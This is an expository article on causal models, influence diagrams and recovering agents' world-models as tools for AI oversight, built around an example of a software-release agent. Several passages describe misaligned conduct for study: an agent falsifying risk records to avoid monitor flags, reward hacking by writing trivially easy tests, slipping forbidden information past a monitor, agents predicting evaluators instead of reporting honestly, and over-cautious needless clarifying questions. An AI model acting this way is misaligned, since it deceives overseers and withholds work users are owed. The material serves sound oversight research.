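# Causal world-models in AI oversight and in AI systems' models of themselves

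## Causal models and what an overseer can ask of them

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for how its direct causes determine it. It can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. The American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright began this tradition in the 1920s, and economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have added to it since. They needed causal models because even a strong correlation in recorded data usually fits several accounts of what causes what, and those accounts imply different results if something is changed.

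Overseers, the people, institutions or programs that monitor or assess AI systems, have the same need. Often the system is an AI agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions such as running programs or editing files, and the overseer's main evidence is a log of those actions and their results. But the overseer has to decide whether to make changes, such as requiring a review before certain actions, swapping one model for another, or blocking something the agent has proposed. A log of the agent running as usual can badly mislead the overseer about what any of these changes would do, even when every entry is correct.

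### Graphs, equations and interventions

The simplest causal model is a causal graph, a drawing with one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the modeller includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that a direct cause can become an indirect one once the modeller adds a variable that carries its influence. Standard graphs contain no loops. By leaving out an arrow from one variable to another, the modeller claims that the first has no direct influence on the second.

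A graph shows which variables depend on which, and a structural causal model also specifies how. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) defines this model as a graph with one equation per variable, V = f(PA, U), where PA is the variable's parents in the graph (its direct causes) and U is everything outside the model that also affects it. The definition assumes that the background terms U are independent of one another. This assumption fails when the modeller leaves out something that influences two of the variables, and much bad causal inference results from such omissions.

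The equations distinguish conditioning from intervening, which ordinary language often does not. Conditioning means updating on an observed value, which carries information about its causes as well as its effects. An intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X=x), sets the value from outside. It replaces the equation for X with X=x, leaves every other equation unchanged, and erases the arrows that point into X on the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates interventions with a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas and the igniter. Someone who sees a low flame on a lit grill can infer that the gas is low. Someone who makes the flame by pouring on kerosene and striking a match learns nothing about the gas, though the meat will still cook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as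 a suitably external causal process with no essential link to human action, so a coin flip or a monitoring program can intervene.

### An agent that decides whether to test

Suppose a software company lets an AI agent ship its releases. Before each release, the agent decides whether to run the full tests, which are slow. 30% of releases are risky (they touch a payment system, say) and the rest are safe. The agent can usually tell which are risky, and it tests 90% of the risky ones and 20% of the safe ones. The graph has three variables and three arrows: riskiness influences both whether the agent tests and whether there is an outage, and testing also influences whether there is an outage. Here are invented figures for 10,000 releases.

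| Release | Number | Outages | Outage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, tested | 2,700 | 540 | 20% |
| Risky, untested | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Safe, tested | 1,400 | 14 | 1% |
| Safe, untested | 5,600 | 280 | 5% |

Testing helps in both kinds of release. But an overseer's log might record only whether the agent ran the tests and whether an outage followed. In such a log, outages followed 554 of 4,100 tested releases (13.5%) and 430 of 5,900 untested releases (7.3%). An overseer who read that difference as the effect of testing would order the agent to stop testing, and the overall outage rate would rise from 9.8% to 18.5%.

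About 66% of the tested releases are risky, against 5% of the untested ones. Riskiness affects both the decision to test and the outcome. This is called confounding. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) gives the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so the programme looks better than it is. In the release log, confounding makes testing look worse than it is, by enough to reverse the sign of its estimated effect.

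In symbols, with r ranging over risky and safe:

P(outage | tested) = Σ P(r | tested) × P(outage | r, tested) = 0.66 × 0.20 + 0.34 × 0.01 ≈ 13.5%

P(outage | do(tested)) = Σ P(r) × P(outage | r, tested) = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 6.7%

P(outage | do(untested)) = Σ P(r) × P(outage | r, untested) = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 18.5%

For tested releases, the sums in the first and second lines use the same outage rates but weight them differently. Conditioning weights them by how common risky releases are among those the agent chose to test, while intervening weights them by how common risky releases are among all releases, because the intervention cuts the arrow from riskiness to testing. So testing every release instead of none would lower the outage rate from 18.5% to 6.7%.

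This correction, called back-door adjustment, needs a log that records riskiness. Without that column, more data will not help, because a log of only tests and outages fits equally well with all releases being alike and the tests themselves causing outages, perhaps by overloading the live servers. The column could realistically be missing, since "riskiness" may be a judgement the agent made but never recorded. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about observed frequencies, given a graph. Hitchcock (2018), in *Supplement to Causal Models*, reports that two teams independently proved it complete in 2006. So if the rules yield no formula, none exists, and somebody has to add an assumption or run an experiment. An experiment is easy in the release case. If a coin flip decides whether the tests run, the raw outage rates will be 6.7% and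 18.5%, up to chance, even if nobody records riskiness.

### Counterfactuals

When an untested release causes an outage, investigators ask a different kind of question, namely whether the tests would have prevented that outage. This question is counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is already known. Wang and colleagues borrow an example that shows how a counterfactual differs from an intervention. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer.

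To answer such questions with a structural causal model, the investigator updates the background terms based on what actually happened, replaces the equation for the variable in question, and then recomputes the outcome. For the release, the update alone raises the chance that it was risky from 5% to 35%, because 150 of the 430 outages among untested releases came from risky ones.

The last step is harder because the answer depends on how luck enters the model. Suppose each release has a fixed amount of hidden trouble in it, and testing only raises the amount needed to cause an outage. Then 116 of those 430 releases would have failed even with testing, so testing would have prevented the outage with probability 73%. If a release's luck when tested is instead unrelated to its luck when untested, that probability is 92%. Both versions predict the same logs and the same result for every randomised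 trial. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) states the general point that observation, intervention and counterfactual form a hierarchy in which each level holds information that the level below cannot express.

Given the graph, the release figures put the probability somewhere between 73% and 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same calculation to a man who developed lung cancer after exposure to asbestos. With cancer rates of 11% among exposed people and 6% among the rest, the range is 45% to 100%. American civil courts ask whether the harm would more probably than not have been absent without the exposure, and the asbestos range doesn't settle this because it extends below 50%. The release range lies entirely above 50%, so a counterfactual probability known only as a range can sometimes be enough to assign responsibility.

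### World-models and self-models

A world-model is a system's or an overseer's representation of how its environment works, used to predict the results of actions. The field uses the term more loosely. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defines a world-model as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of some part of the world. This definition does not require the representation to predict the results of interventions correctly. A system that had learned the two-column release log perfectly would forecast outages well while it only observed, but it would choose wrongly every time if it used those forecasts to decide whether to test.

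A self-model is the part of a system's world-model that represents the system's own outputs, internal states or dispositions. The release agent might represent the fact that it tests most risky releases, or it might test them without representing that fact. These two cases are hard to tell apart from outside. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer trained to answer checkable questions about an assistant model's behaviour. The observer does better than outside models trained on the same data, but the paper leaves open whether the observer reports internal states or has just become good at predicting what the assistant does.

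A self-model also complicates causal prediction, because a model of one's own habits can be accurate until one consults it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who occasionally has a potassium deficiency, which she cannot feel. The deficiency makes her more likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. On her figures, the probability of a migraine is about 65% given that she eats a banana and 12% given that she does not. If she treats eating the banana as an intervention, the probability is 26% either way, so avoiding the banana would not lower her risk. But if Cheryl knows that she is intervening, the graph she started from no longer describes her, because her choice now overrides the deficiency's influence on what she eats.

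### What an overseer can model

An overseer can use these tools to study the agent in its environment, the computation inside the agent, and the consequences of the agent's actions.

When modelling the agent in its environment, the overseer wants to know how behaviour and results would change under a new arrangement, such as compulsory review of certain actions. One notation for such models, the causal influence diagram, marks which nodes of a graph are the agent's decisions and which are its goals. A log made without reviews has no record of what the agent does after one. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about refusals. If the current system never refuses an action, its log contains no case of the agent trying again after a refusal, so the overseer can only put bounds on what would happen or run those cases.

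Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *Knowing When to Intervene*. Each time an agent proposed a tool call (a request to run an outside program), a coin flip determined whether a stronger model reviewed the call or it went straight through. In a simulated shop's customer service, review had an average effect close to zero across all of one agent's look-up calls, but a positive effect on calls that fetched account details. The team also used 2,280 randomised runs with another agent to estimate what nine selective review policies would achieve. They then ran each policy live, and the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlapped for all nine.

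In a coding task with contradictory tests, they instead randomised a hostile message urging the agent to make forbidden edits to the tests. The message raised rule violations by 9.4 percentage points when one attempt remained and by 3.3 after the first failure, though the intervals overlap. All the agents were small models tested on established benchmarks, and the paper says that frontier systems may respond differently.

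Modelling the computation inside the agent serves a different purpose, which is to find out what produced a decision. Two networks can give identical outputs by different routes, so no log of inputs and outputs will settle it. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies language-model agents that ask a needless clarifying question on 82–93% of perfectly clear requests. A probe, meaning a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, could tell almost perfectly whether the question was coming. The authors rightly say that this alone proves little, because the content of the request predicts the behaviour too. So they intervened, setting a single internal coordinate at the moment of decision, and the agent went ahead with the correct action in 72–100% of cases, depending on the model family. Random directions under the same procedure did this at most once in 74 cases.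 The dose was strong, beyond the average value for cases where the agent acts unprompted; at that average, four families flipped only 12–20% of the time. The coordinate is clearly a handle on the decision. Whether it is what ordinarily settles the decision is less clear. (When a simple causal model matches the detailed network under corresponding interventions, researchers call it a causal abstraction.)

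The question about consequences is whether a proposed action would do harm, and the overseer needs the answer before the action happens, when there is no log of it. Worden discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a world-model that would serve as a guardrail. It would assign probabilities to the results of an AI system's proposed actions and block any action whose estimated harm was above a threshold. For the release agent, it might put the outage risk of an untested payment change at 50% and block the change. Worden argues that a model of physical consequences will not be enough, because much of the harm an AI system can do passes through people and institutions. That seems right, and it makes the guardrail far harder to build. He also holds that a tractable theory of a large neural network is impossible, which is why he wants the safety case to rest on the guardrail.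 The one-coordinate result is slight evidence against the strongest form of that claim, since it predicts one narrow behaviour on cases held out from the analysis, but it is far from a theory of a network.

The discussion so far has assumed that the system stays the same while the overseer models it, but it may change. Reflexivity is when an assessment or model of a system affects that system, or when the system itself makes the assessment. The release agent may have a model of its own habits and another of its overseer. If it learns that the overseer investigates untested releases that fail, it may test more, or it may start recording risky releases as safe, and then the overseer's table is wrong because the overseer used it. Zhao and colleagues state that logs can be used to predict a changed system's behaviour only if nothing else changes and the agent does not anticipate the change. When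 they told the agent about a new safety gate in its instructions, it abandoned tasks more often than they would have predicted from the logs. An agent's model of itself can also change its behaviour, since an agent that predicts it will skip a test may decide to run it. Forecasters call a prediction performative if people acting on it changes the chance that it comes true. The natural fix is to add the assessment to the graph as another cause of the agent's behaviour, but the overseer then has to know how the agent responds to each possible assessment, and the assessment depends in turn on how the overseer expects the agent to respond.

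## Diagrams of an agent, its environment and its overseer

Causal influence diagrams mark an agent's decisions and goals on a causal graph. They grew out of a tool that decision analysts developed to help people make better choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used the diagrams to predict what a machine-learning system will do if training makes it good at its objective. An overseer can often make this prediction before the system exists, because the designers decide what it will observe and what they will reward.

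### Nodes and links

A small diagram can represent the software-release agent. The chance nodes, drawn as circles, are facts about the world: which team wrote the release, whether it is risky, and whether an outage follows. The one decision node, a square, is whether to run the tests. The utility node, a diamond, is the agent's reward. Suppose the company deducts 10 points from this reward for an outage and 1 point for the delay that testing causes.

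Arrows into chance and utility nodes still mean direct causation. The earlier graph of the release agent gains arrows from the team to riskiness, and from outages and testing to the reward. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow starts from when it decides. Here the only information link runs from riskiness to testing.

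A decision node has no equation. The agent supplies a policy, a rule for choosing based on what it observes, and the diagram then becomes an ordinary structural causal model. The analysis concerns optimal policies, which have the highest expected reward. With the outage rates from the earlier table, the agent loses an average of 3 points on a risky release with tests and 5 without, and 1.1 points on a safe release with tests and 0.5 without. The optimal policy therefore tests every risky release and no safe ones, losing an average of 1.25 points per release.

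### Four incentive concepts

Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable X can have in such a diagram. Each property has a criterion that anyone can check on the graph without knowing the numbers.

| Concept | Question | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent do better if it saw X before deciding? | After adding a link from X to the decision, X still carries information about utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations |
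| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | A directed path runs from X to the decision, after deleting information links from useless observations |
| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it could set X? | A directed path runs from X to utility, after the same deletions |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent's decision affect its utility by way of X? | A directed path runs from the decision through X to utility |

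The value of information is how much seeing X increases the best achievable reward. If the release agent could not see riskiness, it would do best to test everything and would lose 1.67 points per release, so seeing riskiness is worth 0.42 points. The criterion relies on d-separation, a set of rules for telling from a graph whether one variable carries information about another. Information passes along a causal chain, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the middle variable is known. It does not pass between two causes of a common effect unless that effect, or something downstream of it, is known.

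The team that wrote the release affects outages only through riskiness, which the agent already sees, so seeing the team as well would not raise its expected reward. This holds for any probabilities and rewards, because for any policy that uses an uninformative observation there is an equally good one that ignores it. Conversely, if the diagram allows an observation to carry relevant information that the agent lacks, some choice of probabilities and rewards makes that observation valuable. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the simplest case, in which the agent earns 1 for matching a coin flip. Seeing the coin raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

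The team has a response incentive even though it has no value of information, because a different team would change the riskiness, and every optimal policy responds to riskiness. The criterion first deletes useless observations, which an optimal policy can ignore, so anything the policy must respond to has to reach it through a useful observation. Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. In their diagram, race influences which high school an applicant attended, and the high school influences grades. Every optimal predictor therefore responds to race without observing it. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the incentive.

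Value of control is the benefit to the agent of being able to choose how X behaves. If the release agent could make every release safe, its loss would fall from 1.25 points to 0.5. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an earlier version of the framework, distinguishes two ways such control can help the agent. The variable may affect the reward directly, or it may improve the agent's information. In both cases, X must influence utility by a route that an optimal policy does not ignore, and the criterion checks for such a route.

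But the release agent has no means of making releases safe. The definition of an instrumental control incentive takes this into account. The agent has such an incentive on X if expected utility would change when X took the value it would have had under a different decision and everything else stayed as it was under the actual decision. If the agent tested a risky release and incurred the loss from testing, but got the outage rate of an untested release, its expected loss would go from 3 points to 6, so there is an instrumental control incentive on outages. There is none on riskiness, because skipping the tests leaves riskiness as it was. The incentive therefore requires a path from the decision to X, since otherwise the decision cannot change X, and a path from X to utility, since otherwise changing X makes no difference to utility.

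For all four criteria, a negative result is much stronger than a positive one. A missing path means that no choice of numbers would produce the incentive, while a path means only that some choice would. An overseer also can't tell from the graph which of two incentives is stronger.

### When the reward depends on a monitor

Suppose outages take weeks to show up, so the company now scores the agent on a monitor's flags instead of on outages. The agent writes a record of each release, and the monitor flags any untested release that the record describes as risky. The agent loses 10 points for a flag and still loses 1 point for testing.

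A directed path now runs from the agent's decision to the flag and on to its reward, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the flag. The company partly intended this, because it wants the agent to avoid flags by testing risky releases. If the agent records honestly, its best policy is to test every risky release. It then loses 0.3 points per release, and 9.5% of releases cause outages. But an agent that never tests and records every release as safe loses no points, and 18.5% of releases cause outages. A diagram with a single arrow from decision to flag doesn't distinguish these two ways of avoiding flags, so the modeller has to draw one path through the tests and another through the record.

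The simplest way to remove the incentive is to delete the arrow from flag to reward and use flags only to direct human investigators. This also removes the agent's reason to test. Testing now lowers its reward by a point and brings it no benefit, so the optimal agent still never tests and the outage rate stays at 18.5%. But a false record no longer increases the agent's reward, so the flags may again lead investigators to the risky releases.

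A narrower change removes only the path through the record. The company could have a separate classifier estimate riskiness from the code itself, and flag untested releases that it rates as risky. The agent would still have an incentive to control the flag, but could do so only by testing. However, the company would no longer use what the agent knows about each release. If the classifier misses a third of the risky releases and the agent can tell which ones, the agent has no reason to test those, and the outage rate is 12.5%. The change also assumes that the agent doesn't write the code, since otherwise it could influence the flag through the code it writes.

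*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for making narrow cuts. The designer picks a "delicate" variable, one that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Training then scores each action as though the delicate variable had the value it would have had under some default action, while counting the action's other effects in full. The agent may still change the delicate variable as a side effect, so the method is safe only if undirected changes to it are unlikely to do harm. The paper treats proving this as an open problem. It also shows that no experiment can measure these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so the designer has to compute them from an assumed model.

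Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested removing a different causal path, using language-model agents at Google DeepMind. They aimed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn reward in a way its designers would reject. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its rewards over a whole task, so each action carries a control incentive on every later state and reward. MONA scores each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the outcome. The objective for each action therefore contains no path through later rewards.

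In one MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that was graded by those same tests. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code earned high rewards while doing badly on held-out tests. The model trained with MONA on the same feedback earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests. In another task, ordinary training taught a model to get forbidden information past a monitor, and MONA did not. Reward hacking returned when the approval was computed by letting a frozen model play out the rest of the task.

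MONA's drawback is that the agent cannot learn good strategies whose merit the overseer fails to see in advance. The MONA paper gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that first looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The paper does not recommend the method for current systems, and it notes that the agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. That incentive seems unavoidable in any scheme that trains on an overseer's judgement, because the agent learns through the path from action to judgement to reward.

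### Finding the agents

So far the modeller has decided which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes to settle this by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

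Each ordinary variable in the graph has a second node, called its mechanism, which sets how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. Arrows from other mechanisms to the policy show what the policy adapts to.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 90%, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese is usually on the left, going right gets it 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The diagram therefore has an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy. It has another from the mechanism for slipping, because a mouse that usually slipped the wrong way would do better to aim away from the cheese.

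The discovery algorithm works in three stages.

1. For each pair of variables, mechanisms included, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes the first, and draws an arrow if the second responds.
2. The experimenter then looks for arrows between mechanisms that reveal a goal. The policy must respond to a variable's mechanism even when that variable no longer affects anything else, and must stop responding when the decision itself has no effects. The cheese passes both tests. The mouse's position fails the first, because the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position has no bearing on the cheese.
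3. A variable whose mechanism receives one of these goal arrows is a decision, and a variable whose mechanism sends one is a utility. Decisions and utilities that the arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the right diagram under fairly strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to change every mechanism in a way the agent can learn about, and the agent must respond optimally each time. Their algorithm also wrongly merges two agents that share one utility. Its output depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the true utility, the algorithm labels the direct causes of that utility as utilities instead.

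To try this on the release agent, the overseer could make the tests useless, let the agent find out, and see whether it tests less. A fixed script that tests every payment release would keep testing. Its engineers would have written a different script if they had known the tests would be useless, so the script and engineers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of thermostats and of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the frozen policy does not. Language-model agents are less clear-cut, because the one that Zhao and colleagues told about a safety gate changed its behaviour without retraining.

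The paper uses the algorithm to correct a wrongly drawn diagram of an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward of each possible action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. The algorithm identifies both as agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that estimate. The wrong diagram, which can look reasonable, shows only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its goal. On that diagram the criterion finds no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world or on the reward, which is plainly wrong for a system that acts to get reward. The single-agent criterion doesn't apply to the corrected diagram because it has two agents, but if the modeller merges them into one coarser agent, the expected incentives on state and reward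 appear.

A second case concerns redrawing diagrams to make them safe. Everitt and colleagues considered a recommender system that could get more clicks by shifting its users' opinions. They proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, which deletes the path through the user's later opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the user model came from. If it learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not the model learned this way, and only the mechanism nodes show the difference. Everitt and colleagues did warn that the model must predict the original user's clicks, but nothing in their diagram guarantees that it does. The release company would repeat the mistake if it trained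 its risk classifier on the agent's old records. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria are trustworthy only when no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises two objections to their algorithm. The first is that the algorithm finds an agent in one version of the mouse example and none in another, when the only difference is whether the modeller drew the mechanism nodes. The second is that it gives only a yes-or-no answer, and the paper offers a continuous measure instead. The second objection seems more serious for oversight, since a trained system may adapt to some changes and not to others.

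### Several decisions, several agents

Treating testing and recording as one decision was a simplification. Most AI agents act many times, but the four criteria cover diagrams with one decision. A modeller can sometimes still apply them by fixing the policy for later decisions and analysing the first. van Merwijk and colleagues extended the value-of-information criterion to several decisions. Their proof covers "soluble" diagrams, in which the agent can always find the best rule for a later decision without knowing which rules its earlier decisions followed. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions meets this condition. Even in soluble diagrams, the criterion does not cover the value of remembering a past decision.

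The overseer makes decisions too, such as which releases to investigate. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) points out that an influence diagram for one agent cannot represent strategic interaction, so an adversary appears in it only as part of the environment. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the extension to several agents. Their multi-agent influence diagrams assign each decision and each utility to a particular agent. With two agents, the modeller has to look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies that are each a best response to the other, instead of a single best policy. For the actor-critic system, Kenton and colleagues wrote that an incentive concept for several agents still had to be developed.

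Researchers have also had language models draw the diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an agent first builds a diagram of its task, with its options as decision nodes and aims such as helpfulness and safety as utility nodes. It then reads the diagram before each action and may revise it afterwards. On a benchmark of 4,050 risky coding tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with this method, compared with 31% with an existing safety prompt and 18% with a plain one. Harmful code ran and had its intended effect in 42% of cases, down from 54% with the safety prompt. On harmless phone tasks, two of the models completed up to 14% fewer, mostly because they asked permission before reading the user's messages. On a third benchmark, made up of openly harmful requests, the method did only slightly better than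 existing prompts.

Hahm and colleagues have shown that 2024 models behave more cautiously after writing down causes and consequences, but this is little evidence that the diagrams were correct. A program checks each diagram for loops and disconnected parts, but it cannot check whether the arrows are true. An overseer who wanted to rely on a diagram would have to test its arrows separately.

### The drawn objective and the learned one

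Even a correct diagram shows only what an optimal agent would have reason to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intention, which concerns the reasons it chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. The two have the same graphical criteria, so the graph alone cannot distinguish them. Similarly, the MONA paper acknowledges that its method removes only the incentive that training supplies, so a model that has picked up some other goal may still carry out a multi-step hack.

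Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this gap in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They ask whether training can make an AI system report honestly on things its developers cannot observe. Their diagram has a node for the evaluator, who compares the agent's answer with the evaluator's own best guess and rewards a match. In one example, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. It could learn to report what it believes about the code or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full reward as long as the engineer is right, but they give different answers when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

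The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, meaning agents whose policy is optimal under every variation of the environment in question. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will predict the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would err elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among robustly capable agents may still produce one that predicts the evaluator. The release agent could learn to predict its reviewers if the company trained it to report riskiness using their judgments and they missed subtle payment bugs. The diagram would be the same for an honest agent and for one that had learned to predict the reviewers.

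The second theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and whether they favour honest ones is an empirical question. The theorem also assumes that developers and agent describe the world with the same variables, which may not hold for a very advanced system. The result applies to training methods that judge an agent by its behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution but suggest looking for one in feedback based on the network's internal workings.

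## Recovering an agent's world-model from its behaviour

An influence diagram represents the world as the overseer understands it. The agent acts on its own world-model, which may contain errors or cover things the overseer doesn't know. The overseer can learn what that model contains by studying the agent's choices, because a choice that makes sense under one model often doesn't make sense under another.

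In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests, and that a trivial regulator could satisfy it. They prove a stronger result, that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it. Here "learned" means only that someone who knew what the agent would do after each change could calculate the causal model from that alone.

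### Watching decisions switch

The proof shows how to do this calculation, and the release agent can illustrate it. The theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying images, so we have to simplify the example. If we treat the agent's average losses as fixed scores, testing reduces the loss by 2 points on a risky release (from 5 to 3) and increases it by 0.6 points on a safe one. We also assume that the agent can no longer see which releases are risky and knows only how the company picks them. Its best policy is then to test whenever it puts the chance of a risky release above 23%, the point where the expected reduction in loss equals the expected increase.

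The overseer wants to know how risky the agent thinks team A's releases are. So the overseer tells the agent that the next release will come from team A with probability q, and will otherwise be one that engineers have deliberately made safe. At q = 0 the agent skips the tests. At q = 1, if it believes that half of team A's releases are risky, it runs them. Somewhere in between it switches, and the switching point gives away the belief:

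P(risky | do(team = A)) = 0.23 / q at the switch

The overseer tries many values of q to find where the agent switches. A switch at q = 46% means the agent's figure for team A is 50%.

The same procedure works for team B, except that the overseer mixes in deliberately risky releases, because otherwise the agent would skip the tests. Suppose the result is 20%. Changing the team changes the riskiness, so there is a causal path from team to riskiness, and since the graph has no loops, there is no path in the other direction. The overseer could not have determined the direction from a log in which team A shipped more risky releases.

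Richens and Everitt extend this to graphs of any size by starting with the variables that directly affect the agent's utility and working backwards through their causes. From a single decision, the procedure recovers every variable that influences utility and all the causal relations among them, including relations between variables the agent never observes. It can fail in finely balanced cases. For example, if a variable changes how widely the losses vary but not their average, no decision depends on it. Such cases have probability zero if the parameters are drawn from any smooth distribution.

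Real agents also make mistakes. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by choosing less than optimally. If the release agent's regret can be as high as 0.05 points, it may switch anywhere between q = 42% and q = 50%, and the overseer's estimate for team A could be anywhere from 46% to 55%. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when regret is small, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal influences. Richens and Everitt ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated simulations, each with two hidden variables, to measure how the errors depend on regret.

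Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after any such change. The theorem assumes that the agent does well under every mixture of changes to every relevant variable, with no retraining, when told only what has changed. No existing agent is known to meet that standard. They expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

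### Offering the agent a choice of goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities, which are the world-model the overseer wants to recover.

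A goal is a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching one state, taking a certain action there, and then moving directly to another state. It can also be a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

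Suppose the overseer wants to know what probability the agent assigns to a risky release causing an outage after testing. The true probability is 20%. The overseer gives the agent a goal it can meet either by pressing button A and then having at most k outages in its next 50 tested risky releases, or by pressing button B and having more than k. The agent must test all 50, so it can't influence the count and does best to bet on the likelier range. The overseer raises k from 0, one step at a time. At k = 9, the chance of at most k outages is 44%, so an optimal agent presses B. At k = 10, the chance is 58%, so it presses A. The switch happens at the median number of outages, and the algorithm estimates the probability as (10 − ½)/50, or 19%. The overseer only needs to see which button the agent presses, so the 50 releases don't have to be shipped.

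Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P is the true probability that the action leads to the outcome, P̂ is the estimate, n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent, and δ is its failure rate. Fifty attempts need a depth of 101, because each attempt takes two steps and the button takes one. With a failure rate of 10%, the estimate in the example is within 6 percentage points of the truth. Depth can make up for failure. An agent with a failure rate of 90% at depth 1,001 has the same error bound as an optimal agent at depth 101.

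The bound is least helpful for rare events. With 50 attempts, the most likely count is zero for any very unlikely outcome, and an optimal agent gives the same answers for every probability below about 1.4%. To tell whether an agent puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% or at zero, the overseer would need goals with about 700 attempts. Richens and colleagues take this to show that agents can be competent without knowing about unlikely transitions. It is a problem for overseers, because unlikely disasters are often their main worry. The proof also assumes that the agent can always return to an earlier state, since the algorithm depends on repeated attempts from the same state. It therefore does not cover worlds where an action can destroy something permanently, which is a similar problem for overseers.

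The theorem also gives no guarantee for agents that are competent only at depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for myopic agents, which pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about a result, but not how likely. If every action were equally likely to bring it about, any choice would be optimal whatever the probability, so the agent's choices would put no limits on the probability. An agent trained with MONA, a method that removes the incentive to plan for later rewards, may well have an accurate world-model, but competence at single steps would not guarantee that anyone could recover it from the agent's behaviour.

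The experiment's environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action in each state had at most 5 possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents at each amount of experience. The experiment used a simpler version of the algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

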